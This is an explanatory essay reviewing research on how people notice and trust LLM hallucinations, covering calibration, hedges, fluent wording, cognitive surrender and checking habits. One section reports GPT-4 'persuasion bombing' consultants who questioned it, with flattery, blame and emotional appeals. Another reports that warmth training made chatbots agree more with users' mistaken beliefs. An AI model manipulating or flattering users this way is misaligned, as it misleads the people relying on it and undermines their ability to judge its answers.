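Surveys can reach more people than experiments, but they record only the errors that people noticed. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, largely in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025, using mostly open-ended questions. Of those who used chatbots, 82% knew about hallucinations. When asked whether they had come across one, 68% said yes, 18% said no and 14% were unsure. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their respondents may be better informed about AI than most people.

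Among people who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said the main sign was the poor quality of the content and 5% cited intuition or common sense, neither of which would expose a well-made fabrication.

Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 and collected 96 usable comments on how they identify hallucinations. Slightly more than half described a direct judgement, most often that an answer seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. Others distrusted answers that were too long, too general or had too few sources. Length and vagueness may be reasonable grounds for suspicion, but looking for them would not catch a short, specific invention such as "27%".

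The remaining 46% of comments described checking the answer. About 70% of these involved other evidence, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. The other 30% involved asking the same model the question again, requesting a source or asking how confident it was. One student observed that the model is probably guessing if its answer changes each time. But an answer that stays the same may still be wrong. When Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 20 mechanics questions 100 times each, it gave the same wrong answer to two of them every time.

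A user who judges a chatbot by the errors they remember will tend to overestimate its reliability, because the share of answers in which they notice an error is the chatbot's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. Suppose one model makes subtle errors in 10% of its answers and another makes glaring errors in 8%. At the rates Nahar and colleagues found when they gave participants no warning, a user would notice errors in 2.5% of the first model's answers and almost 4% of the second's, so the first would seem more reliable even though it makes more errors.

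Someone who wrongly dismisses many true answers may underestimate a chatbot's accuracy. Overestimation is therefore clearest among people who count only errors they have confirmed.

The same problem affects the 18% in Ryser and colleagues' survey who said they had never encountered a hallucination. Some may have used chatbots rarely or for safe tasks, such as shortening their own text, while others may have encountered several hallucinations and believed them all. A few respondents seem to have learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey itself, and one said that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". If these respondents had been asked a few minutes earlier, they could have sincerely answered "no" and quite possibly been wrong.

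As the kinds of errors that models make change, the gap between how reliable they seem and how reliable they are could widen. Illingworth no longer receives many invented references, but now sees summaries that overstate real sources, for example by reporting a correlation as a cause. Illingworth also cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the originals. A user can catch an invented reference by looking up the paper's title, but has to read the paper to catch an overstatement.

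## How confident, fluent and friendly wording changes what people believe

Readers who can't judge an answer by its content may judge it by how it is written. This works up to a point with people, since someone who doesn't understand a subject often hesitates or explains it badly. It works less well with chatbots because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, their right and wrong answers can be equally fluent and confident.

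### Fluency

In a 2026 study, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed people chatbot conversations that varied in fluency and accuracy. The participants had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*, so they had some chance of spotting errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, they rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

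The tie suggests that accuracy did matter to these readers, and that they marked the eloquent chatbot down for its errors about as much as they marked it up for its prose. If only fluency had mattered, the eloquent chatbot would have scored higher. However, someone who passes a quiz may still not know the particular facts a chatbot gets wrong, and a person can rate a chatbot highly without believing everything it states.

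### Conversational and polite wording

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, the experiment with the claim about ginger and chemotherapy, tested whether a conversational manner makes false health information more believable. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. The experiment combined the two styles with the four verification options, which ranged from none to a compulsory button, to make eight groups of about 60 people. Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more.

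Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanistic, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions. Thinking of machines this way gives people a reason to be wary of their health advice. A conversational manner makes people less likely to think this way, so they trust the chatbot more, but it is not evidence that the advice is correct.

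The reason for this effect is less certain than the effect itself. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to a "social presence heuristic", roughly the sense of dealing with another person. They modelled their verification tool on ordinary fact-checking, so that users could see whether evidence backed an answer. They expected the tool to counter the assumption that AI is always more objective and accurate than people.

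Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the verification buttons improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious of any answer, true or false.

Politeness seems to work differently. Pak and colleagues found that students were slightly better at resisting invented quiz answers when the chatbot was polite. The researchers had added just two politeness markers, such as "with respect", to answers of about 65 words. This didn't make the students trust the chatbot more. Their average trust rating was 5.7 for the polite version and 6.0 for the neutral one, a difference small enough to be chance. The polite answers could also be odd, which might prompt readers to look at them more carefully. The one about Hearst Castle's invented architect ended by suggesting that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". Pak and colleagues acknowledge that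 novelty may have drawn students' attention, though they doubt that two markers were novel enough.

Research on politeness in older machines is also mixed. Pak and colleagues describe a 2004 flight-simulator study in which Parasuraman and Miller found that polite but unreliable automation led to about the same trust and performance as rude but reliable automation. Later attempts to reproduce the benefits of politeness had varying success, and one found that people performed better with less polite systems when those systems recommended decisions.

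Friendliness can also change what a chatbot says. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*, training for a warmer tone cut chatbots' accuracy by as much as 30% and made them 40% more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. A warmer chatbot could therefore mislead more people even if its tone didn't affect how they judged its answers.

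### How sure the model sounds

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, sounds 95% sure each time, and gets 70 right. A user who trusts that confidence expects five wrong answers but gets 30. The calibration error is the difference between 95% and 70%, or 25 percentage points.

That misjudgment affects which checks seem worthwhile. The three-minute check catches four out of five errors, so if 30% of answers are wrong, it is worth doing whenever an error would waste more than about 12 minutes. A user who believes that only 5% are wrong will check only when an error would waste more than 75 minutes, and so will skip many checks that would have saved time.

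If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and sounds 70% sure of each one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. It would be more useful if the model sounded 95% sure of 50 answers and got 48 of them right, and sounded 45% sure of the other 50 and got 22 right. It would still get 70 right, but 28 of its 30 errors would be among the answers it sounded unsure about.

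Researchers measure these two qualities separately. For calibration, they group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share that were right in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) × |*confidenceᵢ* − *accuracyᵢ*|

Here *nᵢ* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. The model that sounds sure of only half its answers has an error of about 1 percentage point. The other quality, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a model that always sounds equally sure and about 0.81 for the one whose confidence varies.

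In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to models and to people reading the models' answers. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia questions, to that answer being true. Users don't normally see these probabilities. In the first of two experiments, 122 Americans each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

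The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60, not far above chance. So the models had usable information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain some of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to seeing a chatbot handle easier questions would probably have guessed too high whatever the wording. This is less of a problem for the discrimination scores, which depend on whether people gave right answers higher estimates than wrong ones.

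Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a model with reasonable internal confidence would write as if it were sure. First, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may reward a convincing style. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words may be those that support it. The experiments don't test either hypothesis.

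### Length

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of several lengths. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short versions 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all. The 179 participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

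Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the text shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. Researchers have found a similar bias in academic peer review, where people find longer reviews more persuasive even when they contain the same information.

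Reading extra material can make people more confident in their judgments, even if a model didn't write it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims without help had little confidence in their verdicts. When people had retrieved passages or a model's explanation to read, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their verdicts were wrong. Retrieved passages made them more confident than the model's explanations did, so fluent AI writing can't be the only cause of the increase.

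### Hedges, and the right answers they sink

People respond to doubt in a model's wording. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence stated in the answers. Participants were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". This held for all three models.

The experimenters told the models how much doubt to express, whether or not the answer was doubtful, which led to some strange explanations. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. But it had been told to sound unsure, so it invented a reason for doubt. It said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

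The wording of a hedge matters too. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant, possibly because "I'm not sure" suggests that somebody else might know, while "it's not clear" can suggest that medicine has no clear answer.

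But a hedge can make someone reject a correct answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave people simulated trivia answers that opened with different phrases and let them rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
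| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may not mean much, but the difference between 4% and 96% does. In the earlier example, 22 of the 50 answers the model sounded unsure about were right. If people relied on only 4% of those 50, they would set aside about 21 right answers along with 27 wrong ones.

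The harm from an unnecessary hedge depends on what people do instead of accepting the model's answer. In Zhou and colleagues' task, they could look the answer up, so the hedge only wasted some time. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments could rely only on their own knowledge. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

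Hedges are therefore most useful when they mark doubtful answers and the reader can check another source. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of better-placed hedges by reanalyzing only the cases in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's own. In those cases, people's estimates of whether an answer was correct were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. No participant saw only well-matched hedges, so the analysis can't show whether people would learn to take them more seriously over time.

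A hedge that accurately reports a model's confidence is still unreliable if that confidence is unreliable. A discrimination score of 0.75 means that in one out of four comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the model is more confident in the wrong one. Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…" but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's users. A hedge on a whole answer also doesn't show which part is doubtful, which is one argument for highlighting uncertain text instead.

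### When the user pushes back

A user who doubts an answer may challenge the chatbot, as some of the engineering students did when they asked the same model to justify itself. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick studied such challenges in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies to 72 consultants who tried to check its output.

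When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 generally kept it and argued for it harder, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". Its first replies added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort and transparency. Further questions brought a wider mix of tactics, which the researchers sort into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included displays of careful calculation and blaming the consultant, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic relied on precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and writing about what "we" should do.

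Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants, so the 72 who tried to validate the output were apparently a minority. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a person may be persuaded or simply "beaten down enough" to accept the output. But Walsh does not say how many consultants gave in, and the logs are better evidence of how the model behaved than of how much it changed people's minds.

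The education writer Stephen Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position, as a student might defend an analysis against a professor.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* contrasts the consultants' experience with the opposite, familiar behaviour, in which a chatbot immediately admits a mistake and then makes another. Either habit makes a chatbot's reply to a challenge poor evidence of whether its answer was right. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model stands by right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. If it stands by this answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only to 72%. If the model stood by wrong answers just 20% of the time, standing by its answer would raise the chance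 to 91%. The user needs to know how differently the model reacts when it is right and when it is wrong, and a single conversation can't reveal that.

### Whether wording outweighs knowledge

Most of these effects appeared among people who knew little about the subject. Steyvers and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions they expected to be hard for people without specialised knowledge. Participants who rated their expertise higher were no better at judging the models' answers, but self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge. On a typical topic, people expected to get only 30% to 45% of such questions right. The experiment included too few real experts to show whether expertise protects people from persuasive wording.

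The engineering students, who could work through the physics problems themselves, accepted few of GPT-5.1's wrong solutions, although nothing suggests that these were less fluent than the right ones. This is evidence against the idea that good prose overrides what people know. The best evidence for that idea is the *Lord of the Rings* experiment, whose participants had shown some knowledge and still rated the eloquent, inaccurate chatbot as highly as the accurate one. However, they were rating chatbots, while the students were deciding whether particular solutions were correct.

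Those two results may be compatible. Suppose an engaging style triples the odds a reader gives to a claim. A reader with no relevant knowledge who starts at 50% moves to 75% and now believes it. A nurse who gives the ginger claim a 2% chance moves to about 6% and still rejects it. Both would rate the claim as more credible in the engaging version, but only the first would act on it. Average credibility ratings can therefore overstate how much wording affects decisions, particularly for claims that most people already have good reason to doubt.

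The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from the content of its arguments. When Costello and colleagues instructed a model to give only accurate information, it became far less able to promote conspiracies. If a fluent and confident manner had been enough, the restriction should have made less difference, though it may also have led the model to argue less forcefully. Participants' impressions of the chatbot were no guide to its honesty. Those it had tried to convince of a conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those it had tried to talk out of one.

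Wording seems to influence people most when they know little about a subject, which is also when they are most likely to ask a chatbot. A cardiologist might dismiss a confident mistake about heart drugs but accept an equally confident one about tax.

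## Why people go along with answers that may be wrong

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may have stopped thinking, or may have decided the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. An observer who sees only the final answer can't tell which. The experiments behind the term "cognitive surrender" are the best-known evidence that people stop thinking, but their results also support an argument that following the chatbot was sensible.

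### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people made a total of 9,593 attempts at seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these puzzles, a wrong answer springs to mind and the right one takes some thought. In a classic puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one part in that time, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes.

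Most participants had a chatbot running GPT-4o beside the puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they rejected its wrong answers almost three times as often as its right ones, but they still followed 79.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 92.7% of the right ones.

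People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong, which is the 25-point gain and 15-point loss mentioned earlier. These averages include puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. If they did as well on those puzzles as the group without it, they solved about 92% of the puzzles for which they consulted it when it was right, and about 19% when it was wrong.

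The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The unaided group got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting wrong answer as the chatbot, so many people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Accuracy fell from 46% without the chatbot to 19% when people consulted it and it was wrong. This suggests a smaller but still large effect, with the chatbot turning a right answer into a wrong one about 27 times in 100.

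Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People overestimated their accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and about 26 points with it.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, and on that puzzle the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When the chatbot gave hurried people a wrong answer, they followed it 72.3% of the time, about the same as the 74.6% among people with unlimited time. Correct answers from the chatbot offset much of the time limit's effect. Hurried people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1%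 when it was wrong.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they asked for, against 20.0% in the comparison group, but still followed more than half. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity (*d′*) works out at about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others.

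Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, but two later papers examine them separately.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of payment without feedback. Their experiments asked about small visual details in films, and participants could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded people of these terms before every question, payment reduced how often they asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six and raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%.

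Playing for money did much less to make people with AI willing to say "I don't know" again. In the same experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions when nothing was at stake and 41% when money was. For people with AI, the figures were 2% and 8%. Based on those averages, someone playing for money would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and people again almost stopped declining to answer.

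Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback people received in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. In the main experiments, people discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. During the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the model still had.

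When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they went along with the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust a good one, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

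Feedback therefore seems to do more than small payments, though the comparison is rough because the two papers used different questions. Outside experiments, people often get no feedback.

### When following the chatbot pays

A chatbot doesn't have to be very good to be worth following. Let *r* be the share of its answers that are right. If each right answer raises a person's chance of success by 25 points and each wrong one lowers it by 15, the average change is

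25*r* − 15(1 − *r*) = 40*r* − 15.

The average effect is positive when *r*, the share of the time the chatbot is right, is above 15/(25 + 15), or 37.5%. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time adds 21 points on average.

A chatbot that is usually wrong can still help people answer more accurately. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so someone who copied every answer would benefit only if the chatbot did better than that. Participants could benefit from a less accurate chatbot because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

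The threshold also depends on the person. The same calculation, with unrounded figures, gives different results for different groups in Shaw and Nave's experiments:

| Group | Solved alone | Solved when chatbot was right | Solved when chatbot was wrong | Chatbot must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
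| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People with pay and feedback did much better alone, so they had less to gain from a right answer and more to lose from a wrong one. With a chatbot that was right half the time, they solved 63.3% of the puzzles, about the same as without it. (The unaided figures for the third experiment rest on one puzzle per person, so these thresholds are approximate.)

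Chatbots do far better than 53% on many everyday questions, and most people have seen more good answers than bad ones. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence. They accept that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. They argue that following it on these questions could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the questions this way, and they got no feedback that could have shown them, so following the AI could still have been reasonable. When the researchers tried the questions on three leading models, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models had reason to expect a good answer.

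The same objection applies to Shaw and Nave. Their participants had little reason to expect a familiar chatbot to fail half of a set of short puzzles. The experiments show that people are slow to discover that a tool is bad, but not that they were wrong to expect it to be good.

But the break-even calculation gives equal weight to gaining a right answer and losing one, so it doesn't show that people should trust the chatbot either. If a loss matters *k* times as much as a gain, the chatbot must be right more than 15*k*/(25 + 15*k*) of the time for trust to do more good than harm. That is 86% when *k* is 10 and over 98% when *k* is 100.

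Rare errors can also outweigh many good answers. Suppose a chatbot saves a small business owner ten minutes on each of 99 questions, but she then loses 20 hours because of one wrong answer about a tax deadline. The chatbot was right 99% of the time, and she still lost three and a half hours overall.

Following a wrong answer is harder to excuse on a puzzle than on an everyday question, because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. A participant could have found the chatbot's mistake with a little thought and no other source, whereas nobody can work out the colour of a turtle in an animated film by reasoning alone. Shaw and Nave's results are therefore better evidence than the film experiments that people skip reasoning they could have done.

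By the same calculation, following a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise the average score in the first experiment from about 46% without a chatbot to 67%. Someone who also checked its answers could score higher still, so trusting it without checking may be the wrong choice when a check is quick, even if it is better than working alone.

### Right answers that people don't use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Under this definition, rejecting correct advice (underreliance) is a failure, as is following incorrect advice.

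In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people still missed 29% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had the right answer, mostly because they hadn't asked it. They may have been sensible not to ask a chatbot that was so often wrong, or they may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves.

A medical experiment shows more clearly that people can fail to benefit from a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms and asked them to name conditions that might explain them and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all available in 2024. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

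| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using their ordinary sources chose the right course of action about as often as people using a chatbot, and were better at naming a relevant condition.

Some of the information never reached the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out important details. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misread messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

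The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The chatbot offered right and wrong suggestions together, and users couldn't tell them apart, so this wasn't simply a case of people distrusting good advice. If they had trusted the chatbot more, they might have written down every suggestion. About twice as many would then have named a relevant condition, but most of the conditions they listed would have been wrong. If they had been more suspicious, they might have dropped the right suggestions too.

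The results give little reason to expect users to catch a chatbot's mistakes. The study has limitations, however. Participants were acting out someone else's symptoms, and a person in pain may describe their own more fully. The models, when tested on their own, also had the advantage of a complete description written by doctors. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher test scores may not help real users.

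### After people notice an error

People don't necessarily stop using a chatbot when they notice an error. When Ryser and colleagues asked how encounters with hallucinations had affected their trust in AI models, 49% of respondents reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. Only 3% expressed unrestricted trust, so many of those whose trust hadn't changed were probably already wary.

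An unchanged level of trust may be reasonable for people who already expect some errors. If a user has carefully checked 100 answers and found five errors, a mistake in the next answer raises the estimated error rate only from 5% to about 6%. The estimate will be too low if the user misses errors. Someone who thought chatbots never invented anything learns much more from a single error, which may explain some of the large losses of trust.

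About one in nine respondents described adjusting their trust to the situation. One would trust the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. How much an answer matters doesn't change the chance that it is right, so the respondent may have meant that important questions need stronger evidence, as the break-even calculation implies.

Experiments on travel plans come closer to measuring what people would do after an error. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, asked 1,004 students at a Spanish university to imagine planning three days in Barcelona with ChatGPT. All of them saw its recommendations. About half also read that ChatGPT had given the wrong location for a concert hall, recommended a restaurant that did not exist and suggested a bad route. The experiment therefore tested how people react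 to errors they have been told about, not whether they notice errors themselves.

Students who learned of the errors rated ChatGPT's accuracy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the others. The errors reduced their intention to follow the itinerary by making ChatGPT seem less trustworthy. They had no significant direct effect on intention, meaning no significant effect remained after accounting for the students' views of ChatGPT's accuracy, usefulness and trustworthiness. Adding the reported effects together suggests a small overall fall in intention. A nonexistent restaurant made surprisingly little difference, though a traveller can skip the restaurant and keep the rest of the plan.

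Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers*, found a clearer effect. Across six experiments, people had weaker intentions to visit a place when ChatGPT gave incorrect information. The two papers' results may differ because deciding whether to visit a place differs from deciding whether to follow an itinerary, or because the researchers analysed intentions differently.

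The consequences of an error seem to matter more to people than the error itself. In a second experiment with 241 students, Rejón-Guardia and colleagues added a story about a friend who had followed ChatGPT's advice. In one version the restaurant was closed and the transport directions were wrong, and in the other everything went smoothly. Average intention to follow the itinerary was 3.3 out of 7 among students who read the bad version and 4.9 among those who read the good one.

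Rejón-Guardia and colleagues also conclude that an error and a bad outcome are especially damaging in combination, but the evidence for this is weak. They describe the interaction as significant, although its *p*-value of 0.183 is well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Far more students saw an error followed by a bad outcome (123) than an error followed by a good one (47). The experiment supports the simpler conclusion that people are less willing to follow advice after hearing that it went badly for someone else. Neither experiment followed students on a real trip, where a closed restaurant would affect them directly.

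People may also keep using a flawed tool because they think the alternatives are worse. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues cite earlier research in which consumers sometimes adopted AI itineraries with obvious errors because they saw the AI as neutral or its advice as personalised. A traveller who suspects that hotels pay for good reviews might reasonably prefer an AI that makes occasional mistakes, though even an impartial AI can recommend a restaurant that doesn't exist.

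Before chatbots, psychologists worried that people would be too quick to reject algorithms. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that chatbot users can react sensibly to errors they see, since feedback helped them tell the good assistant from the bad one. But chatbots also start with an advantage. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

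### Which kinds of tolerance are reasonable

People can reasonably accept a chatbot's answer without checking it when the chatbot is usually right on that kind of question, an error would do little harm, and they have no better source close at hand. They can also reasonably keep using it after an occasional mistake under the same conditions. They are not necessarily gullible or lazy, and they would miss a lot of good advice if they rejected every answer they couldn't confirm.

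The excuse is weaker when people can check an answer with a moment's thought. The paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had a reason to get the puzzles right, could check the answers themselves and had seen their own mistakes. Yet when they asked the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it more than half the time. Some probably worked through the puzzles and found the chatbot's rationale convincing. But this result is the hardest to explain as sensible delegation, and the best support for the deference view.

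Answering instead of saying "I don't know" is also hard to defend when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. People who get a reply from a chatbot still have to decide whether to repeat it. In the film experiments, people could reasonably have become more confident after seeing the AI's answer, but most had no way of knowing whether the AI was reliable on such obscure details.

Trusting a chatbot is safest where mistakes come to light quickly, because users can then adjust how much they trust it. A traveller who goes looking for a recommended restaurant that doesn't exist learns that the chatbot's recommendations can be wrong. But a school nurse who cites a nonexistent article may never find out, and she would then have one more apparently good experience as a reason to trust the chatbot the next time she needs a reference.

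## How often people check, by their own account and in the record

How many fabrications users catch depends partly on how often they check. Most people say they check at least some of the time. But when researchers tracked people's browsing, they found that many checked every answer, many checked none, and few checked only some.

### What the public reports

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

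People answered that question in their own words, and one researcher sorted the replies. The question followed one about how trustworthy AI results are, which may have reminded some people that checking is the careful thing to do. But a few had mentioned checking at the start of the survey, before the researchers brought up mistakes. One described being "excited but cautious" and feeling a need to verify the results. Several of the researchers work at Google, which has an interest in showing that its users are careful.

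Seventy percent of respondents said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% called its results very trustworthy. But distrust doesn't always lead to checking. Kelley and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 46% of people who had seen AI summaries in search results did not trust them, and someone who distrusts a summary can scroll past it without checking it.

The 75% figure is a share of people, so it gives little idea of how many answers they check. If everyone asks the same number of questions and 75 out of 100 people each check one answer in four, they check about 19% of all answers. If they each check one in ten, the share is 7.5%.

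Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 30 followed its advice, so at least 18 followed the advice without cross-checking it.

Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People may have checked chatbots less because they were less inclined to act on what they read. But the group had only 63 people, so the true rate of cross-checking among such users could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%.

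When people did check health information from the internet, they preferred to ask a health professional. A chat log would not include that conversation.

### What workers report

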